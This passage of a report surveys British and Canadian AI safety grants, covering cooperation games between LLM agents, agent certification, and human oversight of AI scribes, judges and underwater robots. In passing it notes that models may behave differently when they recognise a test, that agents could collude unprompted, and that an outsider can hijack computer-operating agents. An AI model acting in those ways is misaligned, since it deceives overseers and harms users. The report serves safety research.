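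Willis and colleagues then mixed the strategies in different proportions and measured welfare on a scale from 0 per cent (the lowest total the group could earn) to 100 per cent (the highest). In the public goods game, welfare for Claude and GPT collapsed when around 40 per cent of the strategies were collective. Groups of Gemini strategies did well even when all of them were selfish.

In the collective risk game, players could also be too generous, much like Du's two considerate cars. With four players, the group earns 10 units in a round if two contribute but only 8 if all four do, because the extra contributions achieve nothing. Players using the collective strategies contributed too much, and groups did best when about half of their members were selfish. Assistants trained to be as generous as possible would therefore do badly on this test.

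### What users copy

The last experiment simulated 512 users who could switch assistants. In each generation, the users' assistants played several games in randomly drawn groups of 4 or 64. Each user then looked at one other user's earnings, and was more likely to copy that user's model and attitude if the earnings were higher. The team ran the simulation 100 times for each game and group size, with 2,000 generations in each run. The table shows averages over the last 100 generations.

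| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 40% | 4% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 18% | 23% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 56% | 15% | 19% |

In the public goods game, a welfare score of 4 per cent means that the average user earned about 1.04 units a round when everyone could have had 2. The score of 23 per cent in the collective risk game is no better a result, because a group of 64 in which nobody ever contributes scores 24 per cent. Selfish GPT strategies made up 65 per cent of the large-group population in the public goods game and 80 per cent in collective risk.

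Group size matters partly because of the payoffs. In the public goods game, a player who contributes one unit gets back half a unit in a group of four and about 0.03 units in a group of 64. Willis and colleagues suggest that size also matters because a small group sometimes consists entirely of collective agents. Such a group earns more than other groups, and people copy its members. If half of all users are collective, a random group of four will be all collective one time in 16. For a group of 64, the chance is about one in 18 billion billion.

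The simulated users care only about earnings. Willis and colleagues note that the model leaves out brand loyalty, the cost of switching and anything else people might value in an assistant. A patient, for example, might well prefer one that leaves the urgent slots alone. Earnings also have a limited effect on whom the users copy. A user copies another with equal earnings half the time, and one with the largest possible earnings advantage only 73 per cent of the time. The results changed with the strength of this effect, though larger groups remained riskier.

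A second British project also uses games. Antonio Valerio Miceli-Barone, Vaishak Belle and Shay Cohen of the University of Edinburgh won a grant to understand and improve how AI agents behave in competitive and cooperative games. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced*, the theme is how competition or collusion might emerge without anyone designing it. Searches by title and name found no paper from the project.

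### Agents that operate a computer

Adel Bibi, Philip Torr and Adam Mahdi of Oxford study what can go wrong with a single agent that has wide powers, such as one that controls a computer's operating system. In the Oxford Robotics Institute's *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience*, Bibi said agents already do things such as send emails, make bank payments and book travel. The team planned to develop new ways to evaluate these agents and find their weak points, and wanted to work towards certifying and defending them.

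*MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include Bibi and Torr, showed that an outsider can hijack several agents of this kind even while they carry out harmless instructions. The paper first appeared in March 2025, so the research probably began before the grant did.

Certification would go further than testing, because it would guarantee that a certain failure cannot happen under stated conditions. That is hard to do for a language model, because nobody can list everything the model might read, but it is easier for the ordinary software around the model. For example, if a bank lets an agent pay only people its user has approved, up to £50 a day, the user can lose no more than that each day even if someone completely hijacks the model. The project would also count as systemic under AISI's distinction, since it leaves the model unchanged.

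Even perfect certificates for individual agents would not cover how they behave as a group. One agent sending 100 requests a minute does a website no harm, but 10,000 agents that all respect that limit can send it a million requests a minute. Willis and colleagues cite a similar case in which AI crawlers, programs that download training data, took down some small code-hosting websites by competing to copy them.

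### Rules, reputations and penalties

Willis and colleagues conclude that large groups of agents need institutions that support cooperation, such as reputations, communication channels and limits on what an agent may do. Three of the Canadian projects could help build these institutions.

Sheila McIlraith of the University of Toronto wants to give agents rules that people can read. According to Brooks, McIlraith's example is a system that extracts formal rules from a training manual. The plan also covers evaluation for particular settings and a governance model that divides responsibility for an agent's risks.

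For example, a shop's manual might require a manager to approve refunds above C$500, unless the manufacturer has recalled the product. As a formal rule, this becomes

refund > 500 and not recalled → approval before payment.

A program can check every refund against the rule, and a manager can read the program to see whether it matches the manual and what it misses. For example, an agent could pay a refund of C$800 as two payments of C$400, or two agents could each pay half without knowing about the other, and both payments would pass the check. Once someone has noticed the gap, applying the limit to each customer's total takes a few minutes. If the agent had instead learned good conduct from thousands of scored examples, the manager would have no line of code to correct.

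Gillian Hadfield's project at the Vector Institute, Toronto's AI institute, is about the unwritten expectations people have of each other. Hadfield reasons that people disagree about values and have built institutions to reconcile them, so agents should learn to fit into those institutions. She plans to use debate to assess and improve how well agents reason about norms as they interact and learn by trial and error. In a typical AI debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question and a judge decides between them. For example, two agents might argue over whether an assistant may book a clinic's last urgent appointment for a patient with a mild cough. A weakness of debate is that the judge may choose the more persuasive agent even if the other understands the clinic's norms better.

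Reputation can enforce a norm once agents share it. Hadfield co-wrote a 2026 paper on gossip among self-interested agents, which *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) cites. The gossip paper shares the grant's subject, but that does not show that CIFAR paid for it, so this report does not count it as a result of the grant.

It is easy to work out when gossip should be enough. Suppose helping another agent costs 1 unit and is worth 3 to the agent that receives the help. Everyone helps unless they have heard that the other agent is a cheat. An honest agent gains 3 − 1 = 2 units a round. If other agents recognise a cheat with probability *q*, it pays nothing and gets help the rest of the time, so it gains 3(1 − *q*). Honesty pays better if

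2 > 3(1 − *q*), which means *q* > 1/3.

The agents in Willis's games were anonymous, so *q* was zero. Real agents could have names, but *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms* points out that anyone can very easily copy or modify an agent, which lets it escape its past record. A reputation would therefore have to belong to the person or company behind the agent.

Zhijing Jin, also at the University of Toronto, proposes using game theory to prove guarantees about groups of agents. Brooks reported that the guarantees should help policymakers and developers keep control when agents work together. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains one kind of guarantee, which is that following the intended strategy is each agent's best choice.

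A fine could provide this in the public goods game. In a group of four, a contribution of one unit returns half a unit to the contributor, so a player gains 0.5 by keeping the unit. A fine of more than 0.5 for not contributing makes contributing the better choice, whatever the others do. If inspectors catch only one offender in ten, the fine has to exceed 5 units, or about 9.7 in a group of 64.

The proof is sound, but it covers only agents that compare payoffs and pick the larger one. Language models do not always do this. Claude's collective strategies, for example, contributed at a loss. A guarantee for real agents therefore needs either evidence that they respond to fines or a safeguard that works even if they don't.

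Jin also co-wrote an April 2026 paper on elected leaders in groups of agents, according to *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), which cites it. Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind, who worked on the paper from Du's project, was another co-author. The April paper appeared only two months after CIFAR announced Jin's award, so it is more likely to be earlier work than a result of the award.

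### How strongly people care

Rules and penalties can make agents follow a community's wishes, but somebody first has to find out what the community wants. Developers often train models by asking people which of two answers they prefer, which doesn't record how strong the preference is. Clemens Possnig and Elliot Creager of the University of Waterloo and Rohit Lamba of Cornell aim to capture that as well. Davidson mentions quadratic voting as one technique.

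In quadratic voting, each person has a budget of credits to spend across many decisions, and *v* votes on one decision cost *v*² credits. Three votes cost 9 credits and eight cost 64. Each extra vote costs more than the last (1, 3, 5, 7 and so on), so people stop buying votes when the next one is no longer worth its price. Someone who cares twice as much about a decision will buy about twice as many votes.

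Suppose five residents share an assistant that answers their building's phone. They must decide whether it may tell couriers who is away, and each has 100 credits to spend for or against. In one case, three residents mildly favour this and spend 9 credits each, while two fear burglars and spend 64 each against it. In another, four residents are in favour and spend 16 each, while one opponent spends all 100.

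| Method | Three for, two against | Four for, one against |
|---|---|---|
| One person, one vote | 3–2, allowed | 4–1, allowed |
| One credit, one vote | 27–128, refused | 64–100, refused |
| Quadratic voting | 9–16, refused | 16–10, allowed |

Under simple majority voting, the two worried residents have no effect on the outcome, while counting credits lets one determined resident overrule everyone else. Quadratic voting falls between the two. Whether it strikes the right balance is a moral question, and some would argue that safety at home should not be put to a vote at all.

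The method is also open to manipulation, which Possnig's team wants to prevent. A resident who spends 64 credits from one account gets 8 votes, but a resident who splits them evenly among four accounts gets 4 votes from each, or 16 in all. Splitting credits evenly among *m* accounts multiplies the votes by the square root of *m*. Residents of a building can check who lives there, but an online community whose members vote through agents would find it much harder to check who its members are.

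Honest voters can also trade votes. Two people who each spend 64 credits on different decisions get 8 votes each. If they each put 32 credits toward each decision instead, each decision gets 11.3 votes, even though neither person cares more than before. Agents that negotiate quickly for their owners would make these trades easy, so the voting method would need protection from the kind of collusion that the other projects study.

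Matt Ratto, working with Jin, wants to correct what CIFAR calls "sociologically naïve" AI, which relies on surface correlations and so can repeat harmful social biases. The team plans to add modules that reason about causes and social institutions.

For example, an agent that books appointments for a clinic might notice that patients from one district often miss theirs, and start giving them the least popular times. If those times are in the evening and the patients miss evening appointments because the last bus leaves at five, they will miss even more, which will seem to confirm the agent's judgement. An agent that found the cause would offer them mornings. But the bus timetable may not be in the clinic's data, and a model that reasons about causes can also invent a plausible one. CIFAR's description does not give a test for distinguishing real causes from invented ones.

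### From games to deployed agents

So far, the strongest evidence from these projects comes from games, but deployed agents do not play games with two moves and published payoffs. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) explains that researchers still use games because they show how agents decide when the incentives are known. In a real market, an observer who sees prices rise cannot easily tell whether the agents colluded or costs went up.

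The ranking of the models in Du's project changed from one simple game to another, so it is unlikely to carry over to a clinic. Gemini held up best in the public goods game and Claude in the collective risk game. In the common pool game, Gemini was the most robust model in groups of four, but in groups of 64 it reached only 50 per cent of the possible welfare, even when every strategy was collective. A developer therefore could not use one game to certify a model as cooperative, or even use a small group to predict how a large one will behave.

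Other findings held across all three games and all three models. Welfare fell as the share of selfish agents grew, and when users copied one another, groups of 64 did much worse than groups of four. These patterns depend more on the structure of the situation than on any one model, so they are more likely to hold elsewhere.

The wording of a game can affect how agents play, as can its payoffs. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) gives agents the same public goods game in two versions. One calls the four players "teammates working together", and the other describes them as competing for tokens. In both, a token in the shared pot returns 0.4 to each player, so a purely self-interested player should keep its tokens either way, and any difference in behaviour must come from the wording. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* also notes that its results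 depend on the prompt, the context and the model. Millions of users write the prompts for a deployed assistant, and few of them will tell it to be altruistic or selfish.

Models may also recognise an artificial test and behave differently in it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* describes this risk as particularly serious when a simulation is very different from the settings where agents now work. It proposes measuring the underlying abilities and tendencies that make an agent cooperative, and studying separately how each one affects the outcome when agents interact. A version of the same text on the forum LessWrong is titled *Why another round of prisoner's dilemma is unlikely to be helpful*. The prisoner's dilemma is the best-known game of this type, in which two players each do better by betraying the other.

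That criticism applies to Du's project too, because the models were told they were writing a strategy for a game. A strategy written in advance can also behave well for several rounds and then change. Willis and colleagues report that in the public goods game, Gemini's selfish strategies contributed far more often than the other models' selfish strategies in every round except the last, when they were slightly less likely to contribute. A deployed assistant usually decides step by step, using a user's messages and calendar, and may never recognize that it is in a social dilemma.

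The crawlers that took down code-hosting sites are the best evidence that the warning about large groups is realistic. As in the common pool game, many of them competed for a shared resource, and their combined use caused the damage. The game fits telecom networks less well because they have only a few operators, who know each other, sign contracts and can complain to a regulator.

*Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) starts instead from an incident in July 2026 at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It applies a type of game theory for very large populations, in which each player responds to the behaviour of the crowd. Starting from an incident makes it easier to choose a realistic game, though a model fitted to one event may explain only that event.

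Willis and colleagues present their results as signs of risk, not precise predictions, which seems right. The 4 per cent welfare score is not a forecast for any real service, but a company planning to release a million booking assistants should take the drop between groups of 4 and groups of 64 seriously.

AISI's call for proposals asked how researchers could test theories of AI collusion in different sectors. The telecom project is best placed to do that because a network operator can measure dropped calls and energy use. A clinic could run a similar test by letting AI assistants book half of its appointments and comparing how long urgent patients wait in each half.

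## Human oversight, testing and accidents in high-stakes work

Ten of the 20 British grants and five of the 24 Canadian awards concern how people keep AI safe once it is doing real work, such as treating patients, judging cases, inspecting wind farms and running chemistry laboratories. For a few of them, the title is the main evidence that they belong in this group.

An AI scribe, which listens to a doctor's consultation and writes the notes, illustrates the three kinds of protection these projects study. Human oversight means that someone can notice and correct an error, as when the doctor reads the note and sees that the dose is ten times too high. Safety assurance is the evidence and argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A clinic should want this before it buys the scribe. Learning from incidents means finding out why a wrong dose got through, then changing something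 to make a repeat less likely, in other clinics too.

People often treat human oversight, testing and accidents as a single topic. A manufacturer may argue that its AI scribe is safe because a doctor checks every note. That argument depends on human oversight and fails if the doctor has stopped checking. The clinic may not discover this until it investigates an error.

### Over-reliance and loss of skill

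The UK AI Security Institute described two forms of systemic over-reliance on AI to grant applicants. Many people or companies may act on AI's wrong answers, or they may be unprepared when the AI suddenly becomes unavailable. For example, a clinic might prescribe the wrong dose because of an AI error, or be unable to see patients when its AI scribe is down.

Automation bias is an individual's tendency to trust an automated suggestion even against their own judgement. The opposite is algorithm aversion, a general distrust of such suggestions. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on people working with AI, argues that users who lack a good understanding of a system fall back on one or the other. Algorithm aversion can be hard to tell from justified distrust. Medical Economics (2026) reported that 30 per cent of physicians at the University of California, San Francisco,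 had decided against using AI scribes. Some of them had tried one, caught errors and decided that they couldn't trust it. Whether they were too cautious depends on how common and dangerous the errors were, and how easy they were to fix.

Loss of skill takes longer to appear. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) quotes the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described the problem in 1983. Former manual operators were monitoring the automated systems of the day, and the systems were "riding on their skills, which later generations of operators cannot be expected to have". So a new system can look safe for years because the people watching it once did the job themselves.

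People can also become less useful as a check on AI without getting worse at their jobs. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* cites a 2021 study by Fügener and colleagues, who found in their model that people who work with AI can lose, without being aware of it, the knowledge that the AI lacks. Suppose an AI system catches 90 of 100 problems in patients' scans, and a doctor working alone catches 80. If their mistakes are unrelated, the doctor will catch eight of the ten problems that the AI misses, and together they will miss only two. If, after a few years of working with the AI, the doctor catches the same 90 problems as the AI, the doctor has improved but the pair now misses ten problems instead of two.

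Keeping a person involved doesn't by itself make a system safe. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) sorts the risks of workplace AI agents into 15 categories and distinguishes automation, where the agent does the task, from augmentation, where it helps a worker do it. Automation mostly brought risks to the organisation, such as operational failures and financial losses, while augmentation mostly brought risks to workers, including the erosion of their abilities. An employer who chooses augmentation because it seems cautious may therefore be weakening the skills of the people who are supposed to catch mistakes.

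### Trusting more, or judging worse

Michael Inzlicht of the University of Toronto is studying whether an AI system's warm manner causes misplaced trust. According to Davidson, AI-generated empathy can improve clinical interactions but can also manipulate people's trust and undermine medical judgement. CIFAR calls this "deceptive alignment", a looser use of a term that usually refers to a model hiding its goals. Inzlicht plans large experiments to isolate the features that trigger inappropriate trust, and will use signal detection theory to find where empathy makes decisions worse.

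Signal detection theory began with radar operators, who had to decide whether a blip was an aircraft. Unlike a simple count of mistakes, it separates a person's sensitivity, meaning how well they can tell good advice from bad, from how ready they are to accept advice of any kind.

To measure them, an experimenter needs the share of right advice that the person accepts (*H*) and the share of wrong advice that the person accepts (*F*). The function *z* converts each share into a distance along a bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes 1 and 16 per cent becomes −1. Then

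sensitivity = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

readiness to trust = (*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)) / 2.

Textbooks usually reverse the sign of the second measure. The table shows made-up results for doctors who receive the same advice in plain or warm wording.

| Doctors | Accept right advice | Accept wrong advice | Sensitivity | Readiness to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain wording | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |
| Warm wording, more trusting | 93% | 31% | 2.0 | 0.5 |
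| Warm wording, less discerning | 84% | 31% | 1.5 | 0.25 |

The warm wording leaves the less discerning doctors worse off, since they accept twice as much wrong advice and gain nothing. For the more trusting doctors, the effect depends on the stakes. If 950 of every 1,000 pieces of advice are right, the warm wording leads these doctors to reject about 87 fewer pieces of right advice and accept seven or eight more pieces of wrong advice. They are better off overall unless accepting a piece of wrong advice is more than about 12 times as bad as rejecting a piece of right advice, which may well be true for drug doses but probably isn't for advice on which leaflet to hand out.

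The two effects would also need different remedies. If warmth only makes doctors more trusting, reminding them how often the system is wrong might correct this. If it makes them less able to tell good advice from bad, a reminder would push them to reject both, and removing the warmth would be better. Inzlicht's team also plans to design regulatory "circuit breakers", and would need to know which effect these should stop.

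The same distinction helps in interpreting a figure from British hospitals. Newton's Tree, a company that holds an AISI grant, monitors how clinicians use AI. *The Intelligence Layer*, an article on the company's approach, reports that its systems recorded a 15 per cent increase in agreement between clinicians and AI over three months, with no update to the model. The article treats this as a sign of automation bias, which it may be, but agreement alone can't show that. In the example above, the more trusting doctors agree with the AI 90 per cent of the time, up from 81. Doctors who had instead learned to recognise good advice, and who accepted 93 per cent of it and still only 16 per cent of the bad, would agree 89 per cent of the time. The first group accepts twice as much wrong advice as the second, but a hospital could hardly tell them apart without looking at the cases in which the AI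 was wrong.

### Underwater robots

The maritime project has produced a tool for practising oversight. Caitlin Bentley of King's College London leads the project with SeaBot Maritime, which trains people to operate uncrewed vessels, and Frontier Robotics, which makes software for underwater robots. AI is taking over functions that operators used to control, so one person will increasingly manage several machines. King's College London described the problem as one of maintaining operators' skills, because a human still has to step in during an emergency and may steer badly without regular practice.

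Marine Technology News' *SeaBot Maritime, GRi Simulations, Frontier Robotics Deliver Human-AI Autonomous Training Platform* (2026) credits the partners' simulator to the AISI grant. The simulator reproduces the inspection of an offshore wind farm by a remotely operated vehicle, a mission that can cost more than £100,000 in reality. Ocean News' *SeaBot Maritime, GRi Simulations, and Frontier Robotics Take Center Stage* reports that the simulator places corrosion, damaged cables and other faults at random on the turbine foundations, so that trainees cannot memorise where to look. Instructors can change the current, water clarity and sonar noise. They can also make the autopilot deteriorate or the camera fail, and watch how the operator takes over. Frontier Robotics tested its navigation software in the simulator, after earlier tests in a small tank.

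A simulator's most useful feature is that it can produce faults deliberately, even a dozen in an afternoon. An operator whose autopilot works well may wait months for a real fault, and by then may have forgotten what to do.

Gordon Meadow, SeaBot's chief executive, said the team had shown "for the first time, that one operator can safely and effectively oversee multiple ROVs" (remotely operated vehicles). The announcement doesn't include the number of vehicles, operators or errors, and searches found no paper from the project. SeaBot has a commercial interest in the claim because it is turning the simulator into a training product.

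A trial would have to measure what happens when several vehicles need the operator at once. Suppose each vehicle needs the operator's full attention for 5 per cent of the time, at moments unrelated to the other vehicles' troubles. With two vehicles, both need attention at once for about 9 seconds an hour. With four, at least two need it for about 50 seconds an hour, and with eight, for nearly three and a half minutes. The overlaps grow much faster than the fleet, even though the workload per vehicle stays the same. In practice the troubles will often be related, because a strong current or a cloud of silt affects every vehicle in the area, so a trial in which faults arrive one at a time would miss the most important case.

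The mariners in *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (2026) were generally open to AI support, but they worried about reliability, distraction, over-reliance and loss of expertise.

Bentley's project also aims to make the job easier to enter, which may conflict with its first aim. The King's team thinks its results might show that the industry could relax qualifications that now take decades of training or experience. That could bring in people whom the industry has excluded, and it would help with a shortage of operators. But it would also produce the generation that Bainbridge worried about, who supervise a task they have never done by hand. The two aims are compatible if simulator hours can replace hours at sea, but nobody seems to have shown this yet.

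*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), which covers autonomous ships, recommends that remote operators provide evidence of their competence beyond completing a course. It proposes tests that include degraded sensors, delayed communications, supervising several vessels and an emergency handover. The wind farm simulator could already run tests similar to several of these.

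### Workers, councils and programmers

Most workplaces have no operator whose job is to watch an AI system, and the people who notice it going wrong are those who work with it every day. Work for AI Safety, a British project led by Gina Neff of Queen Mary University of London, studies how to use what these workers know. According to the university's profile of Claudine Tinsman, a researcher on the project, the team is working with union leaders through the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions, to design ways for workers to monitor AI risks. It also plans guidance for front-line workers. Searches found no published results from the project.

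A monitoring scheme can miss hazards that workers notice but don't report. A warehouse worker who sees that scheduling software allows too little time to lift heavy boxes safely may keep quiet if they know that the manager chose the software. Unions can help because they can raise a complaint without naming anyone. The TUC (2026) argues that good adoption of AI will need changes to the law and practice of industrial relations and worker voice, which a seed grant cannot bring about.

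Brian Sheil's Cambridge project concerns the people in local government who have to use AI or live with its decisions. Councils are using more AI, according to *AI in local government* (2026). A search by the project's title found no result that credits the grant. Jennifer Schooling, another of the project's leads, co-wrote a related paper on AI ethics in English councils, but for a different Cambridge project. ai@cam (2026), a Cambridge programme on AI, concluded from that paper that ethical frameworks are not enough unless councils keep questioning their routines honestly. Otherwise the exercise becomes box-ticking, and councils rely too much on a form, much as people can rely too much on AI.

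The Canadian project by Jackie Chi Kit Cheung and Jin Guo of McGill University is about programmers who use AI to write, edit and correct code. Brooks describes a plan to interview practitioners, design interfaces with them and test the results, so that engineers understand and control what the AI is doing. Programmers have an advantage over doctors reading notes, because they can run the code and see whether it works. This advantage shrinks if the AI also writes the tests, because an AI that has misunderstood the task may write both a wrong program and a test that the program passes.

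### Judges

John Keers, a barrister who directs Ulster University's Centre for Legal Technology, leads a British project on agentic AI in judicial decision-making. Ulster University's *CLT Team Presents AI and Judicial Decision-Making Research in Vienna* (2025) uses "agentic" for systems capable of independent reasoning or decision making.

Sync NI's *Groundbreaking AI project aims to place Northern Ireland at the forefront* describes a project that would write ethical guidelines and policy recommendations, starting with the courts of England and Wales. Ulster University's *Exploring Agentic AI in Judicial Decision Making* (2025) reports that the team met senior judges at the Royal Courts of Justice in London in July 2025 and presented early findings at conferences that summer. Searches found no final report.

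When the project began, Keers told Ulster University that judges were not using AI to make decisions and that safeguards should come first. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) reports that judges in England and Wales now have access to Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose AI assistant, and guidance on using it. It concludes that AI is being deployed well ahead of independent evidence about its effects on the people the justice system serves. In June 2026 David Lammy, the Lord Chancellor, announced AI legal assistants for judges in the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes.

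Ministers describe these tools as support, but in Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"*, a researcher named Suttle replied that a model doing research and case analysis shapes the decision even if it does not make it. For example, a judge might ask for a summary of 400 pages of evidence and get one that leaves out a witness who placed the defendant somewhere else. Everything in the summary is true, so reading it carefully will not reveal the omission, and the judge gets the case wrong.

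*Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of work on AI in decisions about pretrial release, sentencing and parole, found that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Judges don't seem to be handing those decisions over to software. But the review mostly covers tools that assess risk, such as how likely a defendant is to reoffend. A judge can ignore a risk score, but a judge who ignores a summary has to read the 400 pages it covers. The review also found large gaps in what researchers know about how judges respond to AI advice and how the response varies between them.

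*JudgmentLens* (2026) examines the effort of disagreeing with AI, and tests a tool that helps people make sense of long legal judgments. It argues that keeping a person "in the loop" is not enough if challenging the AI takes too much effort, and that users must be able to skip the AI's explanation, go back to the source, look at other evidence and reach their own conclusion. Linking every sentence of a summary to the page it came from would make this easier, although links cannot lead a judge to a witness the summary leaves out. The study did not systematically show participants known AI errors, so it cannot measure how many they would have caught. Inzlicht's experiments will need to avoid this limitation.

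### Too much to check

AI usually saves time by producing work faster than a person can. People still take time to check that work, so the time saved depends partly on how much they leave unchecked.

NHS England's *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026) estimates that AI scribes could save clinicians up to two or three minutes per consultation. The scribes write longer notes than clinicians do, according to the review that Medical Economics reported, and the physician remains responsible for those notes. If reading a long note carefully takes two minutes, and the estimate does not already allow for that, the reading would use up between two-thirds and all of the saving.

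Suppose a doctor has 600 notes a month, and 12 contain a serious error. The table compares three ways of checking them, using made-up catch rates. A careful two-minute reading finds 90 per cent of errors, and a 20-second skim finds 30 per cent. In the last row, the doctor carefully reads the riskiest fifth of the notes, such as those with a new prescription, which contain 70 per cent of the errors.

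| Method | Time a month | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read every note carefully | 20 hours | 11 | 1 |
| Skim every note | 3 hours 20 minutes | 4 | 8 |
| Read the riskiest fifth carefully and skip the rest | 4 hours | 8 | 4 |

Most busy people will probably skim every note, because they can then say they have checked everything. Closely reading one note in five catches twice as many errors in little more time, though skipping the rest feels negligent. This only works if something other than the scribe picks out the risky notes. If the scribe misheard the doctor and wrote down the wrong drug, nothing would lead it to mark that note as doubtful.

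Even the careful reader's 90 per cent may not last, because errors turn up in only one note out of 50 and people who rarely find anything tend to stop looking hard, as the pharmacists did in the earlier wrong-dose example. Airports partly address this with software that adds images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags, so that screeners regularly have something to find and supervisors can see who finds it. A clinic could plant a few wrong notes in the same way, as long as the software removed each one before it reached a patient's record. The clinic would then know its own *H* and *F*, which hardly any workplace knows now.

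Human oversight can remain effective when AI produces a large volume of output, but probably not if each person is simply given more to review. It needs a limit on how much each person reviews, a good way of choosing what to review, and regular practice on known errors. Paying for these uses up some of the savings that led the organisation to buy the AI, so employers may well neglect them unless a regulator, an insurer or a union insists.

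### Evidence that a system is safe enough

If human checking is unreliable, safety depends more on assurance. Clinical LLM Integration and Oversight (CLIO), led by Haris Shuaib of Newton's Tree, is the British project on assurance in clinics. *The Intelligence Layer* describes a plan to monitor AI scribes from several makers at several NHS sites. Clinics may use a scribe's output for medical coding and follow-up tasks as well as notes, and each scribe relies on several models with different weaknesses. Searches found no results from the project.

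Shand and Morris (2026), who evaluated ambient voice technology for the NHS, observed in *Ambient voice technology in health care* that English clinics are adopting it quickly. In January 2026 NHS England published a registry of 19 suppliers, who certify themselves. Self-certification covers only what the supplier promises at the time of signing, not the effects of later changes, such as when a hospital upgrades a computer system or staff start using the tool differently.

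Newton's Tree already sells a service, built separately from the grant, that monitors for such changes. According to *Newton's Tree's Federated AI Monitoring Service (FAMOS)*, the service tracks the quality of the data going into an AI product, changes in its output, and how staff use it, because products that start safe may not stay safe. The usual alternative is to wait for complaints and accident reports. Leeds Teaching Hospitals NHS Trust's *Proactive AI monitoring in radiology* warns that these often miss a slow decline, and that makers, clinicians and IT staff are unsure which of them should be looking for one.

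Monitoring several sites together makes a change in the error rate easier to detect. Suppose an update doubles the share of a scribe's notes that contain a serious error, from 2 to 4 per cent. A clinic that audits 50 notes a month would expect to find one error before the update and two after it. At the higher rate, it would still find one or none about 40 per cent of the time, so it could easily miss the change. Twenty such clinics pooling their audits would have 1,000 notes a month and expect 20 errors before the update and 40 after. At the old rate, chance alone would rarely produce even 30 errors, so the clinics would notice the increase.

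The advantage disappears if the clinics use different products. Spread over all 19 suppliers on the register, 1,000 notes come to about 53 for each, which is about as much evidence as the single clinic had. A national project would need either far more audited notes or a method that does not depend on people to audit them.

Foutse Khomh of Polytechnique Montréal, with Lei Ma and Randy Goebel of the University of Alberta, is working on assurance for multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text. Brooks reported that existing methods are inadequate for models this complex, and that the team would develop tests, benchmarks and evaluation methods for robotics, software coding and autonomous driving. The work is to be "end-to-end", which for a car should mean testing what the brakes do when the model misreads a road sign, as well as counting the signs it misreads.

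A related British project at Coventry University, led by Qian Lu, studies the systemic risk of using AI-generated data to develop autonomous vehicles. Developers use artificial images because dangerous situations are rare on real roads. But if an image generator rarely produces an unlit cyclist at night, a car trained on its images may not recognise one, and testing the car on images from the same generator will not reveal the fault. Several carmakers that buy their data from one source could all have the same fault.

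Alán Aspuru-Guzik of the University of Toronto is designing safety measures for self-driving laboratories, where AI chooses chemistry experiments and robots carry them out. His three-part plan, as Brooks described it, borrows from the aerospace industry.

A digital twin, a running simulation of the laboratory, would monitor conditions there. If the twin predicts that a flask should be at 40°C and the sensor reads 60°C, something is wrong with the reaction, the sensor or the simulation, and stopping is sensible in each case. A group of AI agents would also oversee the work. How much they add depends on how different they are from one another. Two overseers that each miss one dangerous experiment in ten will together miss one in a hundred if their mistakes are unrelated, but two copies of the same model may miss the same one in ten. The last part is a physical "black box", like the recorder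 on an aircraft. It would not prevent an accident, but it would let people find out afterwards what happened.

Jesse Perla and Kevin Leyton-Brown of the University of British Columbia, with Serena Wang, ask how to certify AI for a particular professional role in fields such as health care and finance. Their approach starts with the job, whereas the Oxford plan would certify agents that operate a computer. Davidson wrote that current rules focus on technical malfunctions and provide no framework for certifying AI for a professional role. The team would test a system's economic rationality and use behavioural game theory, which models how players really choose, to study how the system interacts with others.

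Rationality here probably means consistency above all. Suppose an AI adviser recommends switching from fund C to fund B, then from B to A, and then from A back to C. If each switch costs the client £20, the client ends up in the original fund with £60 less. A test for consistent preferences would catch this adviser, but not one that consistently recommends the fund with the highest commission. Certification would therefore also have to test whose interests the system serves.

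It would also have to account for differences between AI systems and people. A newly qualified doctor can usually manage cases that were not on the exam, because the knowledge needed to answer one question tends to help with similar ones. The project's premise is that AI abilities are becoming superhuman yet unpredictable, so a model's high score in one area is weaker evidence of its ability in another. Unlike a doctor's licence, which covers one person, a certificate for a model might cover a million copies, and the evidence behind it would go out of date when the maker next updated the model.

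Two other British grants belong here, judging by their titles. SAFEHAZ, from the Health and Safety Executive's science centre and a partner called Emlyn Square, is about safe AI in high-hazard environments. Operators of Britain's most dangerous chemical sites must already justify their hazard controls in a report to the regulator, so the SAFEHAZ researchers are well placed to say what that report should cover when AI helps run the plant. AEGIS, led by Alexander Serb and Themis Prodromakis at Edinburgh, is an AI guide for investment strategies, which sounds more like a system that needs assurance than a way to provide it.

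### Learning from accidents

Carl Macrae of the University of Nottingham won a British grant to develop ways to investigate and learn from systemic AI safety incidents. Aviation and health care offer models. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch investigates accidents to prevent future ones, not to assign blame. England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which began work in 2023, has a similar role in health care, and the law protects most of what hospital staff tell it. Both publish their findings so that airlines and hospitals can learn from accidents elsewhere.

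Investigators look for different things when they aren't assigning blame. Suppose a doctor approved a scribe's note with a wrong dose after looking at it for four seconds. A disciplinary hearing would conclude that the doctor was careless. An investigator would ask why four seconds had become normal, and might find causes that would remain if the doctor were replaced: 30 patients a day, notes twice as long as before, and a screen that shows new prescriptions no more prominently than small talk.

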